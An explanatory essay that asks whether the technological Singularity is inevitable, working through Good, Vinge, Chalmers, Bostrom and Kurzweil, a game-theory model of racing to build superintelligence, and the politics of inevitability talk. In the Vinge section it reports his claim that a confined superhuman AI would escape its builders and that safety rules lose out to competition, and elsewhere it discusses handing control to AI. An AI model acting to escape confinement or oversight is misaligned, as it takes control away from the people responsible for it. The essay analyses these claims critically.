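# Is the Singularity inevitable, and what can people living before it still choose?

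## The argument that nothing before the Singularity matters

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds greater than human drive progress so fast that earlier ways of understanding human affairs no longer apply. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have talked about technology in these terms. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating pace of technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in this recollection.

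In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Writers now usually call Good's machine a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task.

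Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first such machine existed. That is a little too confident, because it assumes that each improvement will keep making possible a large enough further one. Suppose the first improvement has size g, and each improvement makes possible another r times as large. The total is then g + rg + r²g and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − r) and improvement levels off; with r = 0.5, all the later improvements together only equal the first. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, at least until physics imposes one.

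By December 2026, AI systems have solved long-open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research behind their own successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both say that the Singularity has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported their remarks in August, when people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. On Good's account, then, the Singularity had not yet begun, because AI systems were not designing their successors on their own.

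Some people go from here to the thought that ordinary life has stopped mattering. Their reasoning, in a reconstruction that belongs to no single author, runs like this:

1. The Singularity will come by about a known date, whatever anyone does.
2. It will undo or surpass everything that people did before it.
3. So the years before it have no lasting significance.
4. So only two acts are worth choosing: to stop it by force, or to be alive when it comes.

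Step 1 relies mostly on Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who held that competition makes the Singularity unstoppable, and on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates it to 2045. *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*, an essay by a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, clearly describes steps 2 and 3. The therapist reports that some people in the field expect AI to bring either doom or utopia soon, and conclude that long-term goals are useless. In the essay's example, Alex works on anti-ageing drugs. He reasons that AI will either destroy humanity or develop such drugs far better than any start-up could, so his work is useless in both cases. He quits his job, then stops running, and one day, while flossing, he wonders why he should care about his teeth in twenty years.

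The two acts in step 4 usually belong to different people. When someone at a 2024 conference asked whether anyone in the audience would live to five hundred, Kurzweil replied "Absolutely", provided that they were still alive in five years (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The journalist Katherine Dee describes both acts in *Fighting technology is futile* (2026). She predicts that some people will move toward Kurzweil and others toward Ted Kaczynski, who killed with mail bombs in the name of resisting industrial technology. She says they are driven by the fear that everyone lives and "nothing you do matters". Dee agrees that nobody can stop progress, but she does not accept the rest of the argument. She thinks people can still change how fast progress comes and on what terms, and that those terms are worth fighting over.

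### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls the Singularity inevitable may mean that it is possible, that it will happen, that it will happen by a certain date, or that its outcome is already fixed. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

According to Good's reasoning, an intelligence explosion can occur if a machine can have human-level design ability and r is high enough. Concluding that one *will* occur also requires assuming that somebody will build the machine and that nobody will prevent it. Facts about computers alone can't establish this, because it depends on what people do.

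Predicting when the Singularity will happen requires still more, and the record of such predictions is poor. Good himself thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but such a machine may still be possible, so the date and the possibility are separate questions. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects more generally that people recognise a singularity only in retrospect, and that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before liftoff (reported in Gilman 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*). The mathematics supports Kelly. A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length, so the shape of the curve doesn't single out any year. A forecaster who wants a date has to choose a threshold on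 other grounds, such as the computing power of a brain or the point at which AI can do a researcher's job, and then defend the choice.

Some people think the Singularity's outcome is fixed but its arrival is not, while others think the reverse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with current techniques, it will kill every person on the planet, but they leave open whether anyone will build it. *We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts superintelligence within about five years, but says the outcome depends on whether people first work out how to build a superintelligence or how to build an *aligned* one, meaning one whose goals are good for humanity. It says everyone dies in the first case and everyone gets utopia in the second.

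This author accepts much of the argument, insisting that money and power will do nothing after the Singularity, even for the head of OpenAI. But the author recommends neither force nor survival, and sees one remaining use for resources, which is to influence which problem people solve first. If the outcome is open, step 4 has left out this option, the only one that counts for this author. Even that picture may be too stark. Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that people foresee heaven on earth or extinction with nothing in between. If outcomes come in degrees, many decisions might make the outcome somewhat better or worse.

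### Certain, or certain unless

Step 1 also depends on the words "whatever anyone does". An event is *unconditionally inevitable* if it will happen whatever anyone does, and *conditionally inevitable* if it will happen unless some stated thing prevents it. The argument requires unconditional inevitability, but most of the forecasts people cite for it support only conditional inevitability.

The Singularity could be very probable and still depend on what people choose. Suppose AI developers have a 95 per cent chance of pressing ahead, and the Singularity is certain if they do and impossible if they don't. Its probability is then 95 per cent, but whether it happens depends entirely on the developers' choice. In symbols, unconditional inevitability requires that P(S | a) = 1 for *every* course of action a that people could take, where S is the Singularity. A forecast gives P(S), which is an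 average over those courses of action, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. P(S) can therefore be very close to 1 even when P(S | a) is zero for some available course.

Actual forecasts tend to be explicitly conditional. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that "on our current path" an AI able to match a laboratory's human researchers would arrive sometime in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. The people building AI also hedge, at least some of the time. Altman said in July that the world was now in the Singularity, but by the end of November he was asking AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.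 Rivals may refuse, but someone who thought the whole course of events was fixed would have no reason to propose limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is gloomier about the alternatives. He says the only plan he knows of that avoids handing control to AI, and is not at least as doomed, is to not build superintelligent AI in the first place. Someone who believed the Singularity was inevitable could not count that as a plan.

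### Why step 4 does not follow

Given this distinction, we can find a problem in the argument without any research. A person who uses force to stop the Singularity must think that force might stop it, and so no longer accepts step 1.

If the fighter only wants to delay the Singularity, then its date was not fixed either. A worse problem for the argument is that the fighter must think some extra years before the Singularity are worth having, which is hard to reconcile with step 3. If the act is instead a protest that nobody expects to succeed, its value does not depend on any lasting effect. If one act can have this kind of value, so can teaching a child to read.

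Staying alive until the Singularity raises a different difficulty, because it makes sense only if there is some chance that the outcome is good for those who reach it. A person who gives even odds to paradise and death still has a reason to be there. But step 2 doesn't provide that chance by itself, since an event that undoes everything might well undo the survivors too. If it spares them, something from before the Singularity does last. When someone reaches it because they exercised for twenty years, the effects of that exercise carry over, even though those years supposedly didn't matter. The same is true of a neighbour's survival and the work of the nurse who kept the neighbour alive.

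The two acts call for opposite beliefs. Force suits someone who thinks the Singularity is bad and preventable, while survival suits someone who thinks it may be good, whether or not anyone could prevent it. If it is unpreventable and certainly bad, neither act helps. The expected date also matters. Alex gives up running because he expects the end so soon that his health in twenty years is irrelevant, but someone who expects the Singularity in twenty years has good reason to run. *How much should we value life?*, an essay that tries to take the Singularity seriously in deciding how much staying alive is worth, praises Yudkowsky for seeing at once that the idea affects every other belief a person holds. It may, but the direction of the effect depends on details that step 1 treats as settled.

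One could repair the argument by weakening its first step to say that the Singularity will come by about a known date *unless force stops it*. Then, without contradiction, a person who dreads the Singularity has a reason to fight it, and a person who hopes for it has a reason to stay alive. But the argument's defender now has to show that only force could stop the Singularity, so that laws, treaties and shared decisions to hold back would all fail, and that nobody can affect what it will be like when it comes. These are claims about how people and institutions behave, and there is historical evidence relevant to both.

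### Popcorn and resignation

Few people would accept the four steps as stated, though many seem to share the attitude behind them. The investor Peter Thiel objected to that attitude in about 2015, in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked which number he should check, on waking from a long nap, to learn whether the slowdown in technological progress was over. Thiel rejected the question, saying that the future is not a "fixed thing that just exists". He said Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* made the same error by presenting a future in which people need only eat popcorn and "watch the movie of the future unfold". He added that the stagnation will never end if everyone takes a nap.

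Thiel's remark is weak evidence that anyone thinks this way, because he is a critic describing a view he dislikes. It works better as an objection to that view. The trends that futurists extrapolate result from what engineers and investors did, and they would change if those people stopped. But Thiel's point is about *everybody* napping. One person can nap without changing the trends, so the Singularity looks most inevitable to an individual among millions.

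Oddly, some engineers say the same thing. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation she had soon after moving to San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories casually told her that once superintelligence arrives, "which we cannot stop at this point", he could see no future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. To Teslo he sounded resigned to waiting for a "pre-destined fate". She found this outlook common in the city, where people talk of self-improving AI as perhaps a few months away.

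He had not given up on everything, though. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. A person who fears one outcome and hopes for another believes that the event is inevitable but its result is still undecided, and he works each day on what will determine that result.

This account comes from one anonymous man, and Teslo had been in the city for three weeks, but the journalist Jasmine Sun has heard similar things in long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading laboratories. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi why they were building a technology that some of them think might kill everyone. Their motives included techno-determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people want, and the wish to avoid ending up in a "permanent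 underclass". A researcher moved by that wish cannot think that nothing before the Singularity matters, because he expects his position now to determine his position afterwards. Sun herself thinks that people can decide which technologies to build.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's rough estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community would support handing control of humanity's future to an AI, an idea that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has rejected. The estimate covers how many people would support this outcome, not how many believe it is unavoidable.

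The belief may have a subtler effect on people who do no such work. Sarah, in *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, writes that earnest belief in a coming Singularity can make everything "land with a little less weight", including a friend's engagement, a death, and a student's plan to study computer science. She tries to resist this, but calls her way of doing so a form of denial because she thinks the forecast may well be right.

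Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced AI, said in September 2026 that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed by it. According to Gilman, Marks said they keep building it because somebody else would get there first if they stopped.

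## Vernor Vinge's claim that competition makes it unstoppable

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because anyone who held back would only let somebody else get there first. Marks gave the same reason thirty-three years later but drew a far weaker conclusion from it.

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, presumably because an obstacle on one would leave the others open. But that reason is weakened by his own account that the first three depend on better computer hardware,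 since all three would fail if hardware stalled.

Vinge also based his dates on hardware, which had improved along a very steady curve for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

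Vinge also acknowledged that the Singularity might never come. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that computers could not think, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A few suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could mean that the computers of the day were too weak by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required. People would have very powerful machines that still could not think. So far this has not happened, since AI now does part of the work of designing its successors.

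### "If it can happen, it will"

Vinge accepted that the Singularity might be naturally impossible, but he didn't think people could prevent it. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it, he argued, progress would continue. He thought advances in automation bring such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

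Competition makes the Singularity unstoppable only if four conditions hold. Each advance must give its owner an edge over rivals, and each rival must want that edge whatever the others do. There must be no authority strong enough to restrain them all. Finally, the advances must add up to superhuman intelligence, so that competition can produce the Singularity even if everyone involved wants only the next improvement. A government that wished to stop would have to refuse one useful improvement in a long series, giving up its benefits immediately while the danger still looked remote.

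Vinge also used competition to argue against the hope that superhuman machines could be kept under control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them and examining their results before use. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would find a way out. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He did not show that this trade-off holds. Buyers may well prefer a machine that does what they ask, and to that extent competition favours control.

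Vinge then qualified the whole argument by writing that "we are the initiators." He argued that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" so that events turn out less harmful than they might. Much of the rest of the paper concerns one such choice, whether to build separate thinking machines or to use computers to make people more intelligent. As an example of the second path, he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it. He wrote that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

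This concession weakens step 2 of the argument, which says that the Singularity will undo or surpass everything people did before it. If initial conditions affect what the world is like afterwards, then some of what people do beforehand has effects that outlast the Singularity, even if it is inevitable. Vinge even thought that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost". Later minds may still *surpass* everything that came before them, but they can do that without undoing it, just as students can surpass their teachers without undoing the teachers' work.

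A defender of step 2 could cite Vinge's next remark, that it may not be clear what the right nudge is. People before the Singularity would then be able to influence it but not know how to use that influence. This is a serious problem, but people can sometimes reduce their ignorance, and ignorance gives them no reason to think the outcome is fixed.

### Competition without anyone choosing

Vinge's claim belongs to a family of views that scholars call technological determinism. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the strong form holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. In the weaker form, society resists, but technology still has the greater influence.

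Critics mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss a claim. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, tried to recover what is useful in it. He argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending largely on the scale they look at. Choices and accidents seem to settle everything in one laboratory over ten years, but economic and military competition matters more across many rival societies over several centuries. A society can reject a technology that would make it richer or stronger, but its neighbours may then conquer it, outsell it or frighten it into changing course, and the technology spreads in any case.

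Dafoe describes the process that Vinge only hinted at, along with the conditions it requires. Some rivals must stay outside any agreement, the advantage must be large enough to decide contests, and the contests must have time to play out. This kind of competition does not favour a technology that ruins its owner as well as its owner's rivals.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on rivalry. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that general progress makes neglected lines of development easier to complete, until "even a tiny effort" is enough.

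This may be a better reason than Vinge's to expect the Singularity eventually. If Bostrom is right, a ban becomes harder to keep as science advances. A single failure is also enough to end it, so a ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

But the conjecture is conditional, and Bostrom says it could be false even when the condition holds. A capability might stay too difficult forever, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. The conjecture also gives no date, so a delay of two hundred years would be consistent with it, whereas step 1 requires the Singularity to arrive by about a known time. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, makes the same point by comparing technology to a door that people decide whether to open, and then whether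 to walk through. Those decisions are separate for most inventions, but people may not get to make the second one for a superintelligence, which makes the first more important.

### Two rivals

A simple game shows when competition has the effect Vinge described. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to build a superintelligence or stop. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B stops | B builds |
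|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by stopping. So A should build regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge is right that a ban nobody can enforce would not change what either side does in it.

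Vinge's governments are in deadly fear, though, and this table leaves out the disaster they fear. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance p of a disaster that leaves both sides with −100 in place of the payoffs above. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − p) − 100p, or 4 − 104p. That is more than the 3 each side gets if both stop only if p is below 1/104, or about 1 per cent. Above that level, a rival who expects the other to stop does best by stopping too.

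If B builds anyway, A faces the danger whatever A does. Building gives A 2(1 − p) − 100p and stopping gives A (1 − p) − 100p, so building is still better. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both sides stopping or both building, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

If A thinks that B will stop with probability q, A should stop when q is greater than (1 − p)/103p, where p is the risk of disaster. With a 1 per cent risk, A has to be 96 per cent sure that B will stop. With a 2 per cent risk, A has to be 48 per cent sure, and with a 10 per cent risk, 9 per cent sure. So the more dangerous both sides believe the technology to be, the less they need to trust each other.

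Promises do little to create that trust. A wants B to stop even if A secretly intends to build, so A has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it. When Altman asked rival laboratories in November to agree on limits, the request alone could not show that OpenAI would keep to them. Each side needs a way to check on the other, such as inspections.

The two sides also have to roughly agree about the risk. If B puts it at half a per cent, B will build regardless of what A does. Knowing this, A does better by building too, even if A thinks the risk is 20 per cent.

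All these numbers are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If the loss from a disaster is 10 rather than 100, building alone is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 7 per cent. The game also assumes that a second project adds no danger to the first. If each project instead carries its own independent risk p, joining a race is worthwhile only while p is below 1/102. Above that, stopping is best whatever the rival does, and the race is no longer stable.

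Real competition can make restraint harder or easier than it is in the game. If ten developers are each 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only 60 per cent. But rivals usually meet more than once. In the original game without the disaster, a side that breaks an agreement gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in every later round if the other side retaliates by building. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good for a side that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat of retaliation works for the many small steps toward superintelligence, but it fails at any step that lets the winner end the contest for good.

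The game also treats each rival as a single decision-maker, but a government can bind the companies on its own territory by law. Some people would also reject the game's payoffs. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases may prefer both sides building it to both sides stopping, in which case the game is not a dilemma for them.

Vinge was wrong to think that competition produces the same result however afraid people are, because fear changes the payoffs and therefore what a rational competitor does. The history of technologies that people held back is a better guide than a payoff table to whether real rivals would manage to stop.

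### What Chalmers left open

Vinge argued about what people will do. The philosopher David Chalmers set out with more care what they would be *able* to do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

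1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will arrive before too long, but he qualified that conclusion and each of its premises with the words "absent defeaters". He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

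He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will in time be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI, because some methods of producing intelligence can't be improved to produce more of it. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, for example, but getting better at it does not make geniuses. Machine learning probably can be improved in this way, since people can usually refine the algorithm or train it for longer.

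The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers pointed out that it depends on more intelligent systems being *proportionately* better at designing intelligent systems. He allowed that this might not hold, in which case improvement would level off, as in the earlier sum when r is below 1.

Chalmers used "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war that destroys the necessary industry, and motivational ones, such as a decision that the Singularity would be bad and nobody should bring it about. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, was unimpressed. In a piece carried by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that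 reading, the argument amounts only to the claim that the Singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

Chalmers's definition of a defeater is narrower than that. If humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, there will be no superintelligence, but not because of a defeater. The capacity for it never existed, so one of the premises is false. Chalmers allowed that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, could count either way. His conclusion is still substantive, because if he is right, only misfortune or choice could prevent superintelligence.

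Chalmers also said that nothing internal to artificial intelligence can rule out these obstacles, so excluding them requires other grounds. Vinge's competition argument provides grounds for excluding one of them, a decision not to build. Together, the two arguments make about the strongest case for inevitability: people will be able to build superintelligence, and rivalry will ensure that they do. But rivalry doesn't protect against disaster, and it may well make one more likely, since a race for a decisive weapon is a good reason to start a war. So even with Vinge's argument added, Chalmers's argument supports only conditional inevitability.

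### Inevitable or likely

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people who expect AI to transform society into strong "transformationalists", who say the change is inevitable, and weak ones, who say only that it is likely. They count Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman as strong transformationalists. Kurzweil has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and Altman described technological progress as "unstoppable" in 2021. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist, because he says the outcome depends on continued development and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither can be guaranteed in advance.

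The strong view requires much more proof. According to Fisher and Severini, even someone who thinks that human-level AI is on its way must hold that intelligence need not be biological, that long-run patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. A strong transformationalist has to be *certain* of all three. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 73 per cent. That is high enough to justify preparing for the Singularity, but not calling it unavoidable. Progress since Fisher and Severini wrote has made it much easier to defend the claim that intelligence need not be biological, but it has done less to support claims about what must happen next in history.

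They also suspect that the weak view gets some of its support from the strong one. In 2014, Bostrom used surveys of experts to estimate how soon human-level AI would come. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran, and people who attend such conferences probably already take the idea seriously. Some of the evidence that the event is likely may therefore have come from people who had absorbed the argument that it is inevitable. This weakens the old surveys but doesn't affect the evidence from what AI systems have done since.

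### Who gains from calling it inevitable

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is more hostile. He observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by announcing a dangerous machine and offering to handle it, company heads present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions in few hands. This suspicion is older than the AI companies, and Dotson (2015) treats the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as well recognised and asks how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

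Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked for this in two essays from 2024, one by Altman and one by Amodei. Altman's essay presents the coming "Intelligence Age" as the latest in a series that begins with the Stone Age, and reduces decades of research to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this makes a set of commercial decisions look like something that simply happened. Anyone who opposes the next Age then seems behind the times, and the writer never has to answer their objection.

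Barkett concludes that both essays present advanced AI as historically inevitable, but the evidence is better for Altman than for Amodei. In the passage Barkett quotes, Amodei makes a hedged claim about politics. He says that humanity was already heading toward democracy and Enlightenment values, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner. Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett did not study whether readers believed them.

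Policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive, according to a study cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). Those who invest on that assumption then need a return, which gives them a reason to keep going. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that even those who warn of human extinction treat AI's course as predetermined. That seems unfair, since the text they chose to represent this group calls for an international halt and an "off switch".

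But a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. The speaker's interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share it, and Vinge provides some. He made the competition argument in 1993 with no AI company to promote, and said he would be more comfortable regarding these events "from one thousand years' remove". Barkett accepts that a self-interested claim can be true, and does not say that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AI will mean.

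The charge that talk of inevitability helps make itself true is harder to answer. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because customers who expect it to fail all withdraw their money. Similarly, Fisher and Severini write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

In the two-rival game with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a developer who thinks the rival is 60 per cent likely to stop should also stop. If confident speeches lower that estimate to 40 per cent, the developer should build, even though the technology hasn't changed. Speeches can have this effect only where restraint was already possible. In the original prisoner's dilemma, building is the better choice whatever the developer expects the rival to do, so speeches make no difference. Expectations affect the decision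 in the two-rival game because the danger is shared, which is awkward for O'Sullivan, who regards talk of that danger as a distraction from present harms.

Predictions can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. Marx's predictions of class conflict helped his followers organise, as Jedlička points out, but also prompted his opponents to resist. People have already responded to forecasts about AI with hunger strikes and attempts to poison its training data, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on its use.

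## Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045

Competition may make the Singularity likely, but predicting when it would happen requires other evidence. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil did the same with much more data, and people who treat the Singularity's date as fixed usually have his date, 2045, in mind.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described how any one method of making computers, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as its potential runs out. He argued that engineers switch to a new method as the old one nears its limit, which starts a new S-curve and keeps improvement across the whole series exponential. He counted five methods since the 1890 US census, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to run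 out by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

Kurzweil gave two reasons why new computing methods should keep replacing old ones. Each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, and as computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on developing them. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food runs out, but he thought that the resources for computing, knowledge and ingenuity, would not run short this century. This makes another new method likely, but it doesn't guarantee one or ensure that it arrives before the old method stalls, and four changes of method in one industry are a small sample. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to a critic on Edge, Kurzweil said that innovation turns separate S-curves into a lasting exponential, so the law depends on people continuing to innovate.

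### Where the two dates come from

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, meaning people could not tell its written conversation from a human's. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2001 essay he expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010, and the fastest one passed it in 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

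The second date comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much computing. The world would by then be spending about $10¹² a year on computers, a billion times $1,000, so the computing power produced in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains. Kurzweil chose to place the Singularity at that point.

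AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billion is the right number. By the same calculation, the computing power people produce each year would already match that of the whole human race in the early 2030s, which sounds disruptive enough. Kurzweil also accepted that hardware is useless without the right software, which he thought would come mainly from scanning and copying the brain. Developers instead got most of the way to that software by training networks on enormous amounts of text, so he overestimated how much neuroscience they would need.

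### What he kept and what he changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates and wrote that the world was on schedule. In March 2025 he called 2045 a "conservative estimate", according to the transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a sceptical post by the economist John Quiggin, has the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose date was forty years away in 2005 and is now nineteen.

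Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 while lowering the threshold for it. He originally tied it to machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. By 2024 he was describing a millionfold expansion of people's own intelligence, and in January 2026 he required only a thousandfold expansion, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. These thresholds do not all measure the same thing, but each factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the sixteen months per doubling that he now gives for computing power. If the date followed from the threshold, lowering the threshold should have moved the date.

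His description of the trend changed as well. In 2001 he stressed that the growth rate was itself rising: computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, then every two, and was "now doubling every year". In 2024 he told Science Friday that the trend was an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means the growth rate is constant. A doubling time of sixteen months is also longer than the one year he gave in 2001. So by his own figures, the rise in the growth rate that he regarded as a law in 2001 has stopped, at least for hardware.

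In October 2024 Kurzweil said that Nvidia's newest chip delivered half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He had expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by 2023, which is 40 times as much, and inflation explains less than a factor of two of the gap. Reaching the 10²⁶ in his 2005 calculation would take about 37.5 more doublings, which at sixteen months each would last until 2074. Kurzweil now adds that software has improved as fast as hardware. If so, the combined total doubles every eight months and reaches 10²⁶ in about 2049. That is close to his date of 2045, but only by counting software gains, which his 2005 calculation did not include.

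In the same conversation, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the Singularity should take until 2045 if AI can do everything any human can by 2029. Kurzweil answered that such machines would merely be like having more humans. By the Singularity he means people merging with AI through tiny robots that connect their brains to it. He also rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. If minds greater than human are driving progress in the 2030s, as he expects, then the Singularity in Good's and Vinge's sense comes well before 2045. His 2045 date is for a feat of brain surgery, and trends in the price of computing can't be used to predict how long that will take.

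### Why an exponential gives no date

Kurzweil has never claimed that progress becomes infinite. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Exponential growth stays finite at every date, but a small change to the equation makes it infinite at a particular date, and another small change removes most of the growth.

Let A be the capability of AI, starting at 1, and suppose that

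dA/dt = g·A^(1+b)

where g is 0.7 a year. The proportional growth rate is then g·A^b. The number b measures whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. Better AI speeds up research, but the easy discoveries go first. If these two effects cancel, b is 0 and A grows exponentially, doubling about once a year. If better AI speeds up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down, b is positive. If difficulty wins, b is negative.

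| | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = −0.5** | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20 |
| **b = 0** | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1,100 |
| **b = 0.5** | 2.4 | 11 | infinite after 2.9 years |

When b is positive, A becomes infinite after 1/(bg) years. With b at 0.1, that takes about fourteen years instead of three. Yet after one year, A differs by only about 3 per cent between b = 0.1 and b = 0. A forecaster would therefore need an extremely accurate measure of capability, which nobody has, to tell whether A will become infinite in about fourteen years or never.

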